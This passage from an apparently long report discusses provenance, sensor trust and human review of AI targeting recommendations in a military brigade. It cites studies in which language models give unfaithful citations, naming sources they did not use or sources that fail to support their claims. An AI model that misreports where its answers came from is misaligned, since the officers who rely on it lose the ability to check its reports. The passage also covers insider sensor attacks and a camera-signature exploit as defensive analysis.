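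If nobody recorded where the reports came from, software can try to reconstruct their origins by looking for similar text. Metales and colleagues showed their models only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. In a simulated stream of news, the models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims.

The method depends on finding the copies. The team's text matcher detected 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but an attacker who sends ten such copies has a 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57 per cent chance that at least one passes as a new source. It detected none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which looks for names and figures absent from the earlier report, caught 91 per cent of these and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17 per cent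 of cases in which journalists had written different articles from one source, because journalists usually add details of their own. An intelligence officer who rewrites a colleague's report probably adds details too. It is much safer to attach the origin when someone makes the observation than to guess it later.

Staff can also test for double counting by comparing the system's position estimates with the true positions of a few vehicles they can verify, such as their own. The average squared error should roughly equal the variance the system reports. If the system reports a typical error of 2.5 m but is typically wrong by 10 m, the average squared error is 16 times the reported variance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats a lasting discrepancy of this kind as a sign of overlooked correlation, a timing error or a wrong estimate of sensor noise.

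### Covariance intersection

Sometimes a unit receives two tracks and has no record of what they share. Covariance intersection is a rule for combining them safely anyway. For one coordinate it is

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x = σ² · [ω·x₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω)·x₂/σ₂²],

where the weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses it to make σ as small as possible. The inverse variances no longer add in full. The rule takes a weighted average of them, so information that both estimates contain counts only once.

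When two estimates each have an uncertainty of 10 m, the rule gives a combined uncertainty of 10 m for every value of ω, because 0.01·ω + 0.01·(1 − ω) = 0.01. This is correct if both estimates come from one scout, but too high if two drones measured the position independently, in which case the correct figure is 7.1 m.

| Method | Both estimates share one origin | The estimates are independent |
|---|---|---|
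| Correct answer | 10 m | 7.1 m |
| Adding inverse variances | 7.1 m, overconfident | 7.1 m |
| Covariance intersection | 10 m | 10 m, too cautious |
| Complete records of origin | 10 m | 7.1 m |

The same idea works for labels. Ahmed describes a general form that raises each probability to the power of its weight before multiplying, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, three reports that each give odds of 9 to 1 combine to 9^⅓ × 9^⅓ × 9^⅓ = 9, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. If the reports were independent, the brigade could have multiplied the odds without weights and reached 729 to 1.

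Covariance intersection is more useful when the sources have different strengths. Suppose a camera locates the vehicle to within 10 m from east to west but only 40 m from north to south, and a radar does the reverse. With equal weights, the rule gives 13.7 m in both directions, which is better overall than either sensor alone, however correlated their errors are. If the errors were known to be independent, the combined figure would be 9.7 m.

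Cros and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. They add that assuming no knowledge is often too pessimistic, since engineers usually know something about how the errors are related. In split covariance intersection, each source divides its variance into a part that may be correlated with other sources and a part known to be independent, such as the noise in its own camera. If half the variance of each 10 m estimate is known to be independent, the combined estimate has an error of 8.7 m.

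Another refinement uses different weights for parts of the problem that are known to be independent. In a simulation by Funk and colleagues with 16 agents and 20 targets, this made the typical position error 33 per cent smaller than with a single weight. *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) points out that a single weight particularly degrades information from a source that sees something the others don't. If one drone has located a vehicle with an uncertainty of 10 m and the other unit has no information about it, a fixed weight of ½ increases the uncertainty to 14.1 m.

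All these rules rely on each source to state its accuracy honestly. If the software weights reports by inverse variance, an insider who claims a standard deviation of 1 m gets 99 per cent of the weight against an honest source that states 10 m. Covariance intersection does even worse, because for one coordinate the smallest standard deviation comes from giving the insider all the weight.

### The Multi-Agent Trust Estimator

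To limit an insider's influence, the system has to estimate how trustworthy each source is, using something other than its signature. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a method for this called the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator. Several vehicles and fixed sensors track nearby objects and send the results to a central computer, which combines them. The insider can invent objects, hide real ones or shift their positions, and can make false objects move realistically enough to pass a test of physical plausibility.

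The method starts by predicting each sensor's field of view, the area it can see. The sensors use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A pulse stops at the first solid object it hits, so the farthest return in each direction marks the edge of the visible area. Without this prediction, the system would treat an uncompromised sensor as untrustworthy for failing to report a car behind a building. Earlier methods often assumed that each sensor could see everything within a fixed circle, which ignores buildings.

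The central computer then compares what each sensor reports with what that sensor should see. A sensor's report of a track counts as evidence for the track, with a strength equal to the system's trust in the sensor. If the sensor doesn't report a track in its field of view, that counts as evidence against the track. Not reporting a track outside its field of view has no effect. The system also uses this comparison to update its trust in the sensors. A sensor gains trust by reporting tracks that the combined evidence supports and by not reporting tracks that the evidence weighs against.

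The system stores its trust in every sensor and every track as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They act roughly as counts of evidence for and against, and the average trust is α/(α + β). Each piece of evidence has a value v from 0 to 1 and a confidence c, and the update is

α increases by c·v, and β increases by c·(1 − v).

Suppose an insider reports a fake launcher in a field that three honest sensors can also see. The system starts with a trust of 0.8 in the insider and in each sensor (α = 4, β = 1), and 0.5 in the new track for the launcher (α = 1, β = 1). The insider's report adds 0.8 to the track's α, and the three sensors, which don't report the launcher, add 2.4 to its β. Trust in the track falls to 1.8/5.2, or 0.35. The system then lowers its trust in the insider to 0.73. Trust in the honest sensors also falls, to 0.78, because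 the system has not yet ruled out the launcher. After three rounds, trust is 0.62 in the insider, 0.76 in the honest sensors and 0.28 in the launcher.

A careful insider would report real vehicles correctly most of the time. If it reports ten real vehicles that the system trusts at 0.95 and one false launcher trusted at 0.1, the system's trust in the insider settles near 0.87. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore give strongly negative evidence extra weight. With a weight of 20, the highest they tried, trust in the insider would settle near 0.34. Trust can also drift back towards its starting value between updates, because a sensor that was reliable an hour ago may have been captured since.

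Finally, the system uses the trust scores when it combines reports. It flags tracks with low trust but keeps them in memory, so later evidence can still change the verdict. When it updates a position, it multiplies the usual correction by the sensor's trust score raised to a power that the operators can adjust. With a power of 1, a report that would normally move a track 20 m moves it 4 m if the sensor's trust score is 0.2.

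### Results in a simulated city

Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method at busy intersections in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four sensing agents in each scene. They tuned its settings on hundreds of randomly generated attacks and then examined three cases in detail.

In the first case, one agent reported false objects that stayed in one place. The method removed 94 per cent of the error that the attack had added to the combined picture. This error includes wrong positions, missing objects and false ones. In another case, two of the four agents reported false objects that moved at random, and the method removed 76 per cent of the added error. The last attack hid two real objects from one agent. It barely affected the combined picture because the other agents could see the objects, but the system still quickly lowered its trust in the compromised agent.

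The paper also reports that the method detects compromised agents with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. That figure appears to come from two scores, 87 per cent for agents and 92 per cent for tracks, in the case with the 94 per cent reduction. The scores measure how close the estimated trust came to the ideal of 1 for an honest agent or real object and 0 for a compromised agent or false object. They don't show that the system would catch nine out of ten compromised agents, and the experiment, with four agents per scene, was too small to establish such a rate.

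### Where trust scores fail

The method assumes that the central computer has not been compromised. An enemy who controls it can ignore the scores or write false tracks directly. In an Army network, this computer would probably be part of the common data layer. Several headquarters could each calculate the scores and compare results, but their agreement would mean little if they all used the same incoming reports.

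Battlefields also differ from the simulation, in which agents produced data ten times a second and had overlapping views. A brigade may have one drone over a farm for five minutes and no other view for an hour. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that the method can't judge a track that only one agent can see. Unlike a radio intercept, lidar also gives an unusually clear record of which areas the sensor could see. The experiments did not cover an insider that also lies about its field of view, for example by claiming that a wall blocked its view of a launcher it chose not to report.

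Colluding sources are a more basic problem. If two of four equally trusted sensors report the same false launcher and two do not, the evidence balances and trust in the launcher stays at 0.5. If three collude, the system comes to distrust the honest one. Two agents were also compromised in the case with the 76 per cent reduction, but their attacks do not appear to have been coordinated. Giving a well-guarded sensor more trust at the start can help, because its evidence then outweighs that of several unknown sensors, but it also makes that sensor a more attractive target. Metales and colleagues also found no defence against sources that agree on a lie without copying each other.

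Double counting can make one insider look like several. If three units relay the insider's track, the system counts four agreeing sources and raises its trust in all of them. Hallyburton and Pajic treat relayed data as a separate problem and assume that each agent reports from its own sensors. An army would have to sort reports by origin before calculating trust.

The most troubling failure occurs when an uncompromised sensor is the only one to detect something real. Suppose a thermal camera detects a launcher under a painted cover while three ordinary cameras show only a lorry. The launcher is in the field of view of all four, so the calculation is the same as for the invented launcher. Trust in the track falls to 0.35, and trust in the thermal camera falls too, even though it was right, so its next warning will count for less.

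The weight given to a sensor's failure to detect an object should depend partly on how likely it was to detect that object, as well as whether it had a clear view. If an ordinary camera detects an uncovered launcher 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, a failure to detect one shifts the odds against a launcher by a factor of about 10. If the camera detects a covered launcher only 10 per cent of the time, the factor is just 1.1. Three cameras that detect nothing then reduce the odds from a thermal report from 9 to 1 in favour of a launcher to about 7 to 1, whereas assuming 90 per cent detection would turn them into more than 100 to 1 against. Even the smaller reduction counts the same evidence more than once, because it treats the three failures as independent when one painted cover caused them all.

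These detection rates are hard to know in war because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. A lone report with low trust should therefore be checked with a different kind of sensor before anyone dismisses it. This matters most when the report would stop a strike. If one scout reports a family in the farmhouse and three drones see nobody, the scout shouldn't be ignored just because the drones outnumber him or her, since they can't see through the roof. An insider could exploit this caution to delay a strike on a real launcher, but the brigade can limit the delay by sending someone to check.

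## Recording where a recommendation's data came from

Software can avoid double counting only if each device and program records the origin of data as it handles them. Rowe describes confirming the provenance of data as a challenging forensic problem because digital systems are so complex. The records should tell the staff:

- which inputs the system used, including its models, settings and instructions;
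- which person, unit or device supplied each input;
- when the observation took place;
- which software and model version changed the data on the way;
- who approved the result, and which version that person saw.

### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records in *PROV-DM* (2013). The model has three types of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an image, a report or a model file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. Since an entity's aspects are fixed, a cropped image is a new entity, and the cropping activity links it to the original.

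The table applies the model to the launcher case. It assumes that the target entry came from the archived satellite image and that the summariser received this entry as background.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming | None | Drone image | Drone platoon |
| Detection | Drone image, detector file | Label "launcher" | Detection software |
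| Interception | None | Radio recording | Signals unit |
| Satellite pass | None | Satellite image | Imagery archive |
| Writing the entry | Satellite image | Target entry | Intelligence analyst |
| Summarising | Radio recording, target entry, language model, instruction | Intercept summary | Signals unit |
| Position reporting | None | Friendly positions | Each unit |
| Ranking | Label, intercept summary, satellite image, target entry, friendly positions, ranking rules | Recommendation | Brigade staff |

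A backward query starts from the recommendation and finds its sources. The software looks up the activity that generated the recommendation, lists the entities that activity used, and does the same for each entity until it reaches those with no recorded source. Apart from the models, instruction and rules, the search ends at four observations: the drone image, the radio recording, the satellite image and the friendly positions. It reaches the satellite image by three routes, because the ranker used the image directly, the target entry came from it, and the summariser used the target entry. The brigade can see that three of the recommendation's five inputs depend partly or wholly on one old image.

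A forward query starts from a source and finds everything built on it. Suppose a new photograph shows that the shelters in the satellite image are now barns. The software finds every activity that used the old image, then everything those activities generated, and so on:

affected(x) = all entities that a chain of "used" and "generated" links connects to x.

Here the result is the target entry, the intercept summary and the recommendation. In a real network it could also include other brigades' recommendations, or a training set and every model trained on it. These items need review but aren't necessarily wrong. The radio recording is still sound, so the signals unit can summarise it again without the target entry, and the brigade can then rerun the ranker.

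W3C distinguishes using an entity from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it, the painting does not derive from that paint. Software can log use automatically, but deciding whether an input had any influence often takes judgement. A forward query should therefore follow every recorded use. This will flag some unaffected items, but checking them is better than missing a recommendation that depends on false data.

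### Identifiers that survive copying, summary and fusion

Both queries rely on each new item linking back to the items it came from. Suppose an officer pastes a screenshot of the satellite image into a briefing slide, and an analyst writes a target entry from the slide. The screenshot has a different hash from the original and none of its metadata, so a forward query from the satellite image will not find the target entry.

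The missing link is harder to notice in a forward query than in a backward one. A backward query from the entry stops at a slide with no recorded source, which is a visible warning. The forward query returns a shorter list, and nothing in it shows that an item is missing. If each step keeps the link 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all the links survive four steps is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, so a recall would miss about a third of the items four steps away.

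How data stays linked to its source depends on what is done to it. An exact copy keeps the original's identifier. An edited version gets a new identifier and a record of the version it came from. The record of a summary lists every document the language model received, since nobody can be sure which ones influenced the text. Printed maps and slides need to show the identifier so that someone who retypes the information can include the identifier too.

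Fused tracks need a more compact method. A track built from 200 detections would need 3,200 bytes to carry a 16-byte identifier for each. It can instead carry a single identifier, while a stored record lists the previous version of the track and the reports added in the latest update. A query can then trace the track back one version at a time. This saves radio capacity, but it works only while the record store is available.

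### Binding the record to the data

A provenance record is useless if someone can attach it to a different image. To prevent this, the record contains a hash of the image, and the responsible person or device signs the record. Any change to the image or the record will then show.

Someone could also delete a whole record from the log. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain of hashes and exposes the deletion. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, so the device should regularly send its latest hash to another machine.

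NATO has three related standardisation agreements (STANAGs) for attaching such information to data. STANAG 5636 defines the core metadata that help users find and use data, STANAG 4774 defines security labels, and STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind metadata to data. According to NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), the binding standard is meant to provide consistency throughout the life of the information and across organisations.

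Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, gives an example of a STANAG 4774 label that names the security policy defining its terms, classifies the message as SECRET, and permits its release to Australia. The label also includes a creation date in April 2025 and a review date in April 2034. Software compares the label with each user's clearance before delivering the message. STANAG 4778 also allows different labels on different parts of a document, so an ally could receive the location of a launcher without the paragraph on how an agent found it.

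STANAG 4778 makes digital signatures optional. A signature lets the receiver check that the label is valid, that it belongs to this data, and that nobody has changed the data since the label was bound to it. It can usually confirm the originator as well. The review date applies to the label, so a valid label with eight years left before review doesn't show that a target entry is current.

A security label governs who may read the data but does not record how they were produced. Since STANAG 4778 can bind other metadata too, an army could use it to attach a PROV record or a reference to one. NATO includes both the labelling and the binding standard in its interoperability profiles for coalition networks, but support in products is less complete. Isode tested its software in multinational trials in June 2025, but its 2026 paper still lists much of the support as planned.

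### Full records and short references on thin links

The graph in the table has 20 records, 12 for entities and 8 for activities. If each takes 300 bytes, their text totals 6,000 bytes, but signatures can be much larger than the records they protect. In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, Campbell (2026) gives 64 bytes for a common current signature and 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, a new signature designed to resist quantum computers. Campbell assumes that a high-frequency radio carries 9.6 kilobits, or 1,200 bytes, per second.

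The reference in the table below consists of a 16-byte identifier and a 32-byte hash of the full record, which stays at headquarters. The times exclude protocol overhead and retransmissions.

| What the unit sends | Size | Time at 9.6 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 records, each with an ML-DSA-65 signature | 72,180 bytes | 60 seconds |
| 20 records, each with a 64-byte signature | 7,280 bytes | 6 seconds |
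| 20 records with one ML-DSA-65 signature for all | 9,309 bytes | 8 seconds |
| Reference with one ML-DSA-65 signature | 3,357 bytes | 3 seconds |
| Reference with a 32-byte shared-key code | 80 bytes | 0.07 seconds |

At 60 recommendations an hour, fully signed records would use the entire link. Using one signature for all 20 records takes far less time, but the receiver must then trust that the sender checked the original signatures. Campbell proposes shared-key codes for routine reports and full signatures for detections that may support targeting. This seems a reasonable compromise, although a shared-key code doesn't identify the sender.

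A more serious drawback of a short reference is that the brigade can't look up the full record once the link to headquarters fails, so it can't discover that three of the inputs depend on the same satellite image. The sender can avoid this by adding the identifier and observation time of the original source behind each input. The launcher case needs six such pairs, because the intercept summary has two original sources. At 20 bytes a pair, they add 120 bytes, which take a tenth of a second to send. For a recommendation to strike, this extra information is well worth the capacity.

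### Checking records while disconnected

A unit that has lost its link can still verify signatures if it has stored the public keys and certificates it needs. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person or device. But without a link, the unit can't learn that headquarters has revoked a certificate.

Suppose a brigade loses its link to headquarters at 09:50 but can still receive its scouts' local radios. The enemy captures a scout's tablet at 10:00, headquarters revokes its certificate at 10:20, and the brigade's link returns at 16:00. For six hours, the brigade's software will accept whatever the enemy signs with the tablet. Certificates that expire after four hours would end the danger by 14:00, but they would also lock out honest scouts who can't reach headquarters to renew theirs.

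Campbell's design reduces a device's authority in stages. For the first 24 hours after its last successful check, the device keeps all its permissions. For the next 24 hours it may classify objects and report them, but not recommend attacks. After 72 hours it may do little more than transmit a beacon. An enemy could extend these periods by setting the device's clock back. To prevent this, the device needs tamper-resistant timekeeping, and it loses all authority if its clock shows a time before the mission began.

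Campbell analysed the design on paper and did not test a prototype. The 24-hour limit, which commanders can change, would not have protected the brigade in the example. A shorter limit would help, but it would also let an enemy stop recommendations by jamming the link for long enough. It is probably better to let the device keep reporting and display a warning that it has not checked for revocations since 09:50. A person can then seek other evidence before acting on anything that depends on one scout's key.

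When the link returns, the device uploads its log and downloads the missed revocations. The software flags everything signed with the captured key since 10:00 and runs a forward query from each flagged item. It can't decide which reports to flag from their written times alone, because an enemy with the key can write 09:30 on a report made at noon. A report is safer if a trusted server received it before the capture.

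The units may also have edited the same target entry while they were apart. Keeping only the latest edit could erase a correction, so the software should keep both versions until a person resolves the conflict. PROV helps because it can store each unit's records as a separate bundle, a named set of provenance statements with its own author and date.

Revocations can fail to take effect even on the open internet. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack exploited a flaw in a Nikon camera that used C2PA, a standard for signed provenance records in images, to get a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Other verification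 sites still accepted the falsified images, heise online's *Photo news* reports. An army should therefore test whether every program that checks signatures also checks for revocations.

### Sources the user may not see

Some recommendations depend on a secret agent or an intercept method that the user is not allowed to know about. The provenance record can be more sensitive than the data, since it may be harmless to share a launcher's location but not the name of the person who reported it. In W3C's example of a document's history, restricted items appear only as identifiers. A classified source can be listed the same way, so the user sees that it exists without learning what it is.

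If the same source identifier appears on ten reports from one town, a reader may guess that someone there is supplying them. A system at the higher classification can prevent this by giving the source a new identifier in each recommendation and comparing the real identities itself. A plain hash of a short, predictable report can also reveal its text, because a reader could hash likely sentences until one matched.

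Several facts can help the user judge a hidden source without exposing it:

- its general type, such as human, radio or image, if that is safe to reveal;
- the grades for the source's reliability and the information's credibility;
- the approximate time of the observation;
- whether it shares an origin with any other input in the recommendation;
- an office that can answer questions about it at any hour.

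An officer with access to the source should sign this description so that the user knows who is vouching for it. The user must still trust that officer's judgement. The officer's office must also run forward queries on the hidden part of the graph. If it finds that an agent lied, it can tell the brigade to withdraw an input without explaining why.

### Which inputs determined the output

A log can establish which inputs a model received, but not which of them determined its output. The simplest way to estimate an input's influence is leave-one-out attribution. The software removes one input, runs the model again and measures the change:

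sᵢ = score with all inputs − score without input i.

Leave-one-out, which measures how much the score changes when one input is removed, can give misleading results when inputs repeat each other. Suppose the ranker gives the launcher a score of 0.8. Removing only the satellite image leaves the score at 0.8 because the target entry contains the same information, and removing only the entry also leaves it at 0.8. Removing both lowers it to 0.5. Leave-one-out therefore gives each input a contribution of zero, although together they account for 0.3 of the score.

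*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called RISE, which credits an input only for what the other inputs can't supply. This prevents an attacker from making a claim look important by repeating it. But under the paper's mathematics, two exact duplicates both score zero, even if the information they share decided the answer. An officer who saw the two zeros could wrongly conclude that neither input mattered.

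Shapley values avoid this by averaging an input's effect over different combinations of the other inputs. In the example, with the remaining inputs fixed, the image and the entry would each get 0.15. But the officer needs to know how much the recommendation depends on the satellite image as a source. The software can use the provenance graph to measure this by removing the image and the entry, regenerating the intercept summary without the entry, and rerunning the ranker.

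These tests take time because they run the model repeatedly. For 50 inputs, leave-one-out needs 51 runs, while testing every combination would need 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Faster methods fit a simple model to a sample of combinations, reuse earlier calculations or substitute a smaller model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once. A unit short of time could test only the inputs a strike would depend on most.

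If a language model learned from old intelligence reports during training that a missile unit hides at the farm, removing the target entry may not change its answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods on models before and after training on relevant documents. On one of the models, each method's rankings before and after training agreed at only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. A low attribution score for an input may therefore mean that the input was irrelevant, or that the model had already learned what it contained.

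A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, may help to separate these cases. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used one to judge whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. When the text was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92 per cent of answers to memory. Relying on misleading text when the answer required memory increased errors by up to about 70 per cent, and relying on memory when the answer required the text increased them by about 30 per cent. An army can use such a probe only if its supplier provides access to the model's internals.

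### How far to trust a language model's citations

A language model can also cite a source for each sentence it writes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. For example, a summariser might take a claim about the farm from its training data and cite a new scout report that happens to agree. The citation would be correct but not faithful, and the staff would wrongly think the claim came from the scout.

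*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats and improves a 2025 experiment by Wallat and colleagues that tests for this. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the original article was still available.

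The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. Three models trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. The experiment could probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. All four models had about seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

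Van Dort and Heuss found a possible cause by swapping parts of a small model's internal state between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether names in the document matched names in the question, and the model's representation of its answer was not among the most decisive factors. Each question was simple and asked for a single fact. If military summarisers work in a similar way, they could cite a report that repeatedly names the right village for claims that came from somewhere else.

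The sources a model cites may also not support its claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the leading models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. Support fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Another language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true figures may be higher. Developers have released stronger models since.

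Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent. But in the paper's own tests, 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses that models cited were fabricated, a problem such benchmarks miss. A military system can easily catch invented references by checking that each cited identifier exists in its database and was among the documents the model received. Checking that the document supports the claim, and that the document's own source is reliable, is harder. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark tests the whole chain from source to claim.

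The screen should therefore show the log of inputs separately from the model's citations and any attribution scores. The log records what the software did. A citation gives the officer a place to start checking, and an attribution score is an estimate that may be wrong. A forward query should always use the log, because a recall based on citations would miss any document that influenced the model but wasn't cited.

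### What a perfect record can't establish

A complete and untampered record can still describe false data, such as a drone's image of a wooden decoy. But the record makes it easier to find another sensor that viewed the same spot, and to withdraw everything based on the image once someone discovers the decoy.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that provenance and data quality can support trust in an AI system's account of current conditions, but help least when the system predicts enemy behaviour or proposes a plan. The advice to the brigade contains all three. The provenance record can help verify that a vehicle stood beside the farm road four minutes ago. It gives much less support to the claim that the crew is preparing to fire, and it can't settle whether striking now is better than waiting.

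## Reviewing a recommendation before acting on it

The officer who approves or rejects the strike on the suspected launcher can't recheck everything in the provenance record. Before the recommendation reaches the officer, software can verify signatures, compare observation times with age limits and group the inputs that share an origin. The officer is then left with the questions that need judgement or a second source: whether the picture shows a launcher, whether anyone is in the farmhouse, and whether a strike is the right response.

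### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day and keeps 20 reviewers on duty around the clock. The time available for each recommendation is

20 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 28.8 minutes.

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Georgia Tech (2026) quotes, so 1,000 recommendations a day is a realistic volume. If a hypothetical staff of 20 reviewers is on duty at all hours and one person checks each recommendation, each gets 28.8 minutes. A recommendation with twelve inputs then gets 2.4 minutes per input. This staffing requires at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts.

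A team that can handle the average load can still fall hours behind after a surge. If a review takes 20 minutes, the team can finish 60 an hour, more than the 42 recommendations that arrive on average. But if 200 arrive in one hour during an enemy attack, 140 are still waiting when it ends. The team then reduces the backlog by only 18 an hour, so clearing it takes almost eight hours, and by then most of the drone images are useless. An enemy could cause such a surge with cheap decoys.

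According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, review is useful only if the decision window is longer than a competent reviewer needs. When the window is shorter, the paper recommends taking the action out of the review queue and letting the machine act within preset limits. Few armies would accept that for a strike on a farm, so they would need more reviewers or fewer recommendations.

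Sorting recommendations by how easily staff can undo them can free a lot of time. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 recommendations concern easily reversed steps, such as moving a drone. At five minutes each, they take 4,500 of the day's 28,800 reviewer-minutes, leaving about four hours of reviewer time for each of the 100 proposed strikes. A new entry in the target database shouldn't get the quick review, though, because even if staff can delete it, a strike may depend on it before they do.

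### What to check first

Even with half an hour, a reviewer should start with the checks that prevent the most harm per minute. A rough measure is

priority = p · d · h / t.

Here p is the chance that the input is false, which rises as the data age. d is the chance that a false value would change the decision, which is close to 1 when the advice depends on a single source. h is the harm from acting on the false value, which is greatest when the consequences are serious and irreversible. t is the number of minutes the check takes. The table uses invented values for the launcher case.

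| Check | p | d | h | t | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the friendly positions current? | 0.02 | 1.0 | 100 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Does the picture show a launcher, and is it still there? | 0.20 | 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Is the farm empty of civilians? | 0.10 | 1.0 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Do the shelters in the satellite image still hold vehicles? | 0.30 | 0.4 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Does the intercept summary match the recording? | 0.10 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.1 |

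The reviewer checks the friendly positions first, although they are the least likely to be wrong, because the check takes a minute and an error could kill a platoon. The satellite image is the most likely to be out of date, but the reviewer checks it fourth because other evidence might still support or rule out the strike.

All five checks take 23 minutes in total, which reviewers have time for on an average day. During the surge, keeping up would leave them only six minutes per recommendation, enough for the first two checks but not the search for civilians. A priority score can't justify striking without that search. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* explains that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing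 Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. Some checks should therefore be compulsory for every strike, however long the queue is.

A reviewer can also miss an error because the software has removed the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice, whereas in the triage trap the commander sees only one. The brigade's screen should therefore show the best rejected explanation, for example "timber lorry", and the evidence for it. Someone should also regularly review a sample of what the ranker discarded.

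### Experiments with military reviewers

Recent military experiments give only limited support to many writers' assumption that officers will approve whatever the machine recommends. Some showed the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

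In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials, including those where the advice was correct, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but this is uncertain because the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they were tested.

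The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion was much more common than bias. This comparison is doubtful because the paper seems to count trials in which a cadet already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the paper counts 516.

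Rejecting a machine's correct output can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

A larger study used a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information closed the gap. He cautions that this is a single study with clear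 limitations. The study measured willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

In other simulations, people trusted AI too much. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill them. Participants reversed their decisions when a robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant who received a robot's advice described following it blindly. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since people who defer to a machine may not notice they are doing so.

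These results are more compatible than they seem, because reviewers can distrust AI in general and still follow it when they are unsure of their own judgement. An army therefore needs to know which conditions make its own reviewers miss errors.

### Why a reliable machine can weaken review

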